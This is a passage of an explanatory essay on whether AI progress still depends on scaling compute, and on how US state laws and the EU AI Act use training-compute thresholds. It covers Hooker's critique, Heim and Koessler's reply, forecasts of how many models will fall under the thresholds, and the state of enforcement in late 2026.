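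Leading researchers have changed their minds about this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known early believers in scaling, now holds a view close to Hooker's. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years from 2026 as a new age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* called it premature to declare the death of model scaling, and criticised industry leaders for reversing themselves on the question. It also warned against trusting their forecasts, a warning that applies equally to Sutskever's old and new positions.

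### Compute spent on reasoning

Developers usually make reasoning models with reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct answer. The model also learns to use long chains of reasoning, which take more inference-time compute.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which Falcon 180B scores 112 and Llama-3 8B scores 116. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, scores 133. R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same pre-trained network and released a month later, scores 140. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Despite its vast training compute, it scores 138, five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

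Hooker treats inference-time compute as an alternative to scaling. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats it as part of scaling, arguing that using more compute in training and inference is "fundamentally what allows AI capabilities to advance". They agree on the facts but define "scaling" differently. Hooker's thesis concerns pre-training, and R1 shows how much a developer can gain without a new pre-training run. But a model that reasons for longer uses more compute, so its success is no reason to expect companies to need fewer chips. Its success is also consistent with a literal reading of the bitter lesson.

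Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can keep producing such gains with little additional compute. In October 2025 he estimated from OpenAI's charts that raising a score on a hard mathematics test from 20% to 80% takes either about 100 times as much inference-time compute or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Developers could afford the first increases in reinforcement learning compute because they started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two stages use equal compute, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concluded that developers would have to rely mainly on inference-time compute. They pay for that compute again each time somebody uses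 the model.

### The record to late 2026

Progress has not slowed since Ord made that argument. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning, and by about 14 points a year from September 2024, with reasoning models. The record was 150 in October 2025 and 162 in June 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to The Epoch Brief, compared with about 168 on the earlier trend. Epoch AI had updated the index's statistical method days before, so this comparison may not be exact.

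Scores like these suggest that models are still improving at useful tasks, but they don't show why. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was the more likely explanation, which is what Hooker would expect.

Total spending on compute is still rising steeply. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These figures also cover experiments and serving customers, so they don't show how much compute went into training the newest models.

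Reaching a given level of performance has become far cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, or about 47% a quarter. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. The price of compute fell much more slowly over the years Roodman and Bye compared, so cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the change.

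These are the costs of using a model and exclude the cost of training it or any larger model it learned from. The savings also haven't reduced spending at the frontier. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose even as the price of a given level of performance fell.

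## What the argument means for compute thresholds in law

Under a compute threshold, developers take on extra duties if training their AI model used more than a set amount of computation. Hooker's 2024 essay was about two such thresholds. President Biden set one at 10²⁶ operations in an October 2023 executive order. Developers above it had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. The EU set the other at 10²⁵ FLOP in its AI Act. Developers above it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure.

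The tenfold gap between the EU threshold (10²⁵ operations) and the American one (10²⁶) made a practical difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the computation costs about $7 million at the EU threshold and $70 million at the American one. In July 2024, a handful of models were probably above the EU threshold, but no developer had officially reported one above the American threshold.

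### Hooker's case against a fixed number

Hooker objects that neither government explained why extra scrutiny should begin at 10²⁶ or 10²⁵ rather than somewhere lower or higher, and she thinks the American figure probably shaped the European debate. The executive order also had a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that much compute, but Hooker sees no sign that it or the models close to the threshold were decidedly riskier than earlier ones.

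Heim and Koessler offer a partial rationale for the thresholds. The US threshold sat just above the largest models of the time, where nobody knew what abilities might appear, and the EU threshold sat among the largest existing models. This explains where each threshold stood relative to other models, but not why a particular amount of compute should be dangerous.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date as methods improve, and which way it should move depends on its purpose. Suppose a government chose 10²⁵ FLOP because of what models trained with that much compute could do. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the threshold would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ within two years to cover models with the same abilities. Suppose instead the government wanted to cover only the leading models. If their training compute kept growing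 fourfold a year, the threshold would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ over the same period. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 128. This supports another of Hooker's demands, that governments state which risks they have in mind, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a threshold is too high or too low.

Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a finished system capable. A model can reason for longer, search for documents, use other software or read a whole book before it answers, and little or none of this adds to its training FLOP. Companies also combine several models in one product, and in 2024 neither government had made clear whether to add up the models' training compute.

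Hooker found the count of training operations underspecified even for a single model. One developer may do the first stage of training and another may continue from there, so someone has to decide which operations to add together. Developers sometimes average the weights of several models into one. Others build a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. The count could cover all the experts or only the active ones, and Hooker recommends counting all of them.

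DeepSeek's models show how much such choices matter. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters in its main network, about 37 billion of which are active for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The approximation C ≈ 6ND gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if N includes every parameter and 3.3 × 10²⁴ if N includes only the active ones. The lower figure is closer to the number of operations the computers performed, and it puts V3 below the EU's threshold. R1, the reasoning model built on V3, needed comparatively little further training, so it falls below the threshold too. Yet R1 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index, which makes it the kind of near-frontier model that Hooker feared in 2024 a fixed threshold would miss.

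A single compute threshold also affects different kinds of models unequally. A multilingual model needs more compute than a single-language model to perform as well in each language. Hooker, whose lab specialised in multilingual models, worries that a threshold could penalise developers for serving more people.

### A threshold that moves

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index and examine the top 5 to 10%. The index would combine several measures, which could include compute, tests for particular dangers such as help with biological weapons, and some measure of general quality. Regulators could also rank similar models together, for instance by separating biological models from general ones. She expects this to give new safety institutes a predictable workload and to bring models already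 in use under scrutiny.

In 2024 Hooker feared that the thresholds would be "decorative" because they covered so few models. Since then, the worry about workload has grown. Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025. They forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP.

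To get these figures, they projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and estimated how much of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that amount among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's intervals, but that is a weak test because they had fitted the method to the same years. The forecast also includes models that their developers may never offer in Europe and leaves out many less prominent ones.

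Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model so far. The table below compares the three kinds of threshold. The first and last columns come from their median forecasts. The two middle columns apply a 10% rule to invented totals. In one, developers release 200 models every year. In the other, the number starts at 200 and grows by half each year.

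| Year | New models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Top 10%, steady total | Top 10%, growing total | Within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 20 | 68 | 15 |

A percentile rule keeps the workload steady only if the number of models stays steady. If that number grows quickly, the rule can create more work than the fixed threshold it replaced. A threshold tied to the largest model keeps the workload steadier, although the forecast of how many models it would cover in any one year is very uncertain, ranging from roughly 6 to 35.

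A percentile rule keeps the workload steady, but it flags a set share of models whether or not they are dangerous. If only 5 of the 200 models in 2025 were dangerous, the top 10% would include at least 15 harmless ones. If 100 of the 675 models in the growing total were dangerous in 2028, the rule would miss at least 32 of them, even with a perfect index. The problem gets worse if small models keep catching up, as Hooker's evidence shows they have been. An ability that puts a model in the top 10% this year may be ordinary in two years, and the rule would then stop flagging models with that ability, although it had become no less dangerous.

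Hooker's precedents fit a different kind of rule, one with a threshold that moves but doesn't cover a fixed share of cases. She cites the EU's poverty line, set at 60% of median income, and an American consumer-credit threshold that is adjusted for inflation. In principle, a country could have nobody with an income below 60% of the median. The equivalent rule for AI would be to examine every model that scores close enough to the best ones, however many there are.

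She also argues that fixed limits suit stable quantities with a bell-shaped distribution, while the amounts of compute used for AI models are heavily skewed and change fast. One of her examples of a successful fixed limit is the blood alcohol limit for drivers, but that limit works because alcohol impairs driving in a known way. If people began to drink more, no government would raise the limit to keep the share of offenders constant. Compute is only loosely connected to harm, and adjusting the threshold over time doesn't fix that.

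The index is the more promising half of the proposal because it could include tests of what a model can do, but it is also harder to run. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in a prompt can change a test's result, and that it is very hard to prove a model lacks an ability. A ranking would also need scores for every model, including the great majority that nobody has reason to worry about. Developers could not know before training whether their model would make the top 10%, since that would depend on what everyone else released.

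### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing partly in answer to Hooker, concede that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". Compute is related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, but each link is imperfect, so the relationship weakens with each step. In a simple linear chain where each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

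They defend thresholds as a first filter. Crossing one should lead to notification and closer evaluation, which should determine the safety measures the model needs. Other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the risk in detail only if it does.

Compute has practical advantages as a legal threshold. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they can estimate the compute before they start, when there is no model to test yet. An early estimate matters for precautions such as protecting a model from theft, which must be in place during training. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. A high threshold also mostly spares universities and small firms, because large amounts of compute are expensive.

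Heim and Koessler complain that Hooker misrepresents the existing laws, which is partly fair. She recognises that the thresholds trigger reporting and scrutiny, but much of her criticism treats them as ratings of risk. In one of her examples, two models have equal training FLOP, but only one has had safety training. Treating them alike is not a flaw in a filter if the next step is an evaluation that can distinguish them.

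When a compute threshold is used as a filter, catching harmless models is less serious than missing dangerous ones, because nobody may look at the missed models again. Hooker's point about capable small models therefore still holds, and R1 is a good example of it. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and suggest adding other triggers, such as capability tests or the number of users, as compute becomes less informative.

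Part of their reply is out of date. They recommended counting only pre-training because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's compute, and at most about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew. Reinforcement learning now adds far more than that, and in Grok 4 it apparently used about as much compute as pre-training. They also expected improvements after pre-training to be too small for a model to overtake others with far more pre-training compute, but the results of o1 and R1 against GPT-4.5 suggest otherwise.

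A better argument for thresholds comes from a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They argue that efficiency gains let more developers reach a given level of performance, and also let every developer get more from the compute it already has. Suppose a new method makes training ten times more efficient. A laboratory with 10²⁴ FLOP can now do what used to take 10²⁵, and one with 10²⁶ can do what would have taken 10²⁷. The second laboratory is still ahead by a factor of 100, so it will probably be the first to encounter any new danger.

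This is a strong reason to watch the developers with the most compute, even if Hooker is right that methods matter more and more. The argument depends on large laboratories learning of new methods about as soon as everyone else, which is usually a safe assumption. But it applies only to new dangers. Once a dangerous ability has appeared at the frontier, developers far below the threshold can reach it as training comes to need less compute. Pilz and his co-authors draw the same conclusion and urge governments to prepare defences for when such abilities are widespread.

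### The law in December 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but state laws still use its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than that amount. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, and it reserves the heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

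The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has applied since August 2025. The main change to the AI Act this year was the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the Act. It rolled back nothing already in force, according to an independent guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

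The EU's threshold is less rigid than Hooker's criticism suggests. A model that crosses it is only presumed to be among the most advanced, and the developer can try to rebut that presumption with evidence such as benchmark results. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one of the most advanced, using criteria that include its data, abilities and number of users. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. The underlying legal test already changes over time, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones of its day. These provisions were in the Act before Hooker published her essay.

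The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also settle many of the questions about counting compute. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's abilities before release. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. When developers merge models, they add up the compute behind each. Every operation counts equally, however precise the arithmetic, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

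Distillation remains a large gap in compute thresholds because the compute that trained the teacher model doesn't count towards the student's total. There is a practical case for excluding it, since one teacher can have many students, but the total is then a poor measure of how capable a distilled model is. Compute used to run a model isn't counted either.

The European Commission takes the opposite view to Hooker's on safety training. A developer can't escape classification by arguing that its safeguards have made the model safe, but it can use those safeguards to meet the duties that follow from classification. This is reasonable if classification is meant to make developers show that their safeguards work.

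The Commission also concedes in the guidelines that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A lower EU threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission based it on eight models with around a billion parameters, whose compute ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The guidelines contain no such evidence for the 10²⁵ threshold and rely on the Act, so Hooker's complaint about that number remains unanswered.

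Lawmakers have adopted Hooker's milder proposals. They use criteria besides compute, define more carefully how to count compute, and have arranged to review their thresholds. Neither the EU nor the two states have adopted a percentile rule or a single index of risk, and each still starts from a fixed amount of compute.

The success of the EU's more flexible system will depend on people who can judge individual models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according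 to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the forecast of 165 models is right, there would be between four and five models per staff member by the end of 2028, not counting any the unit examined below the compute threshold.
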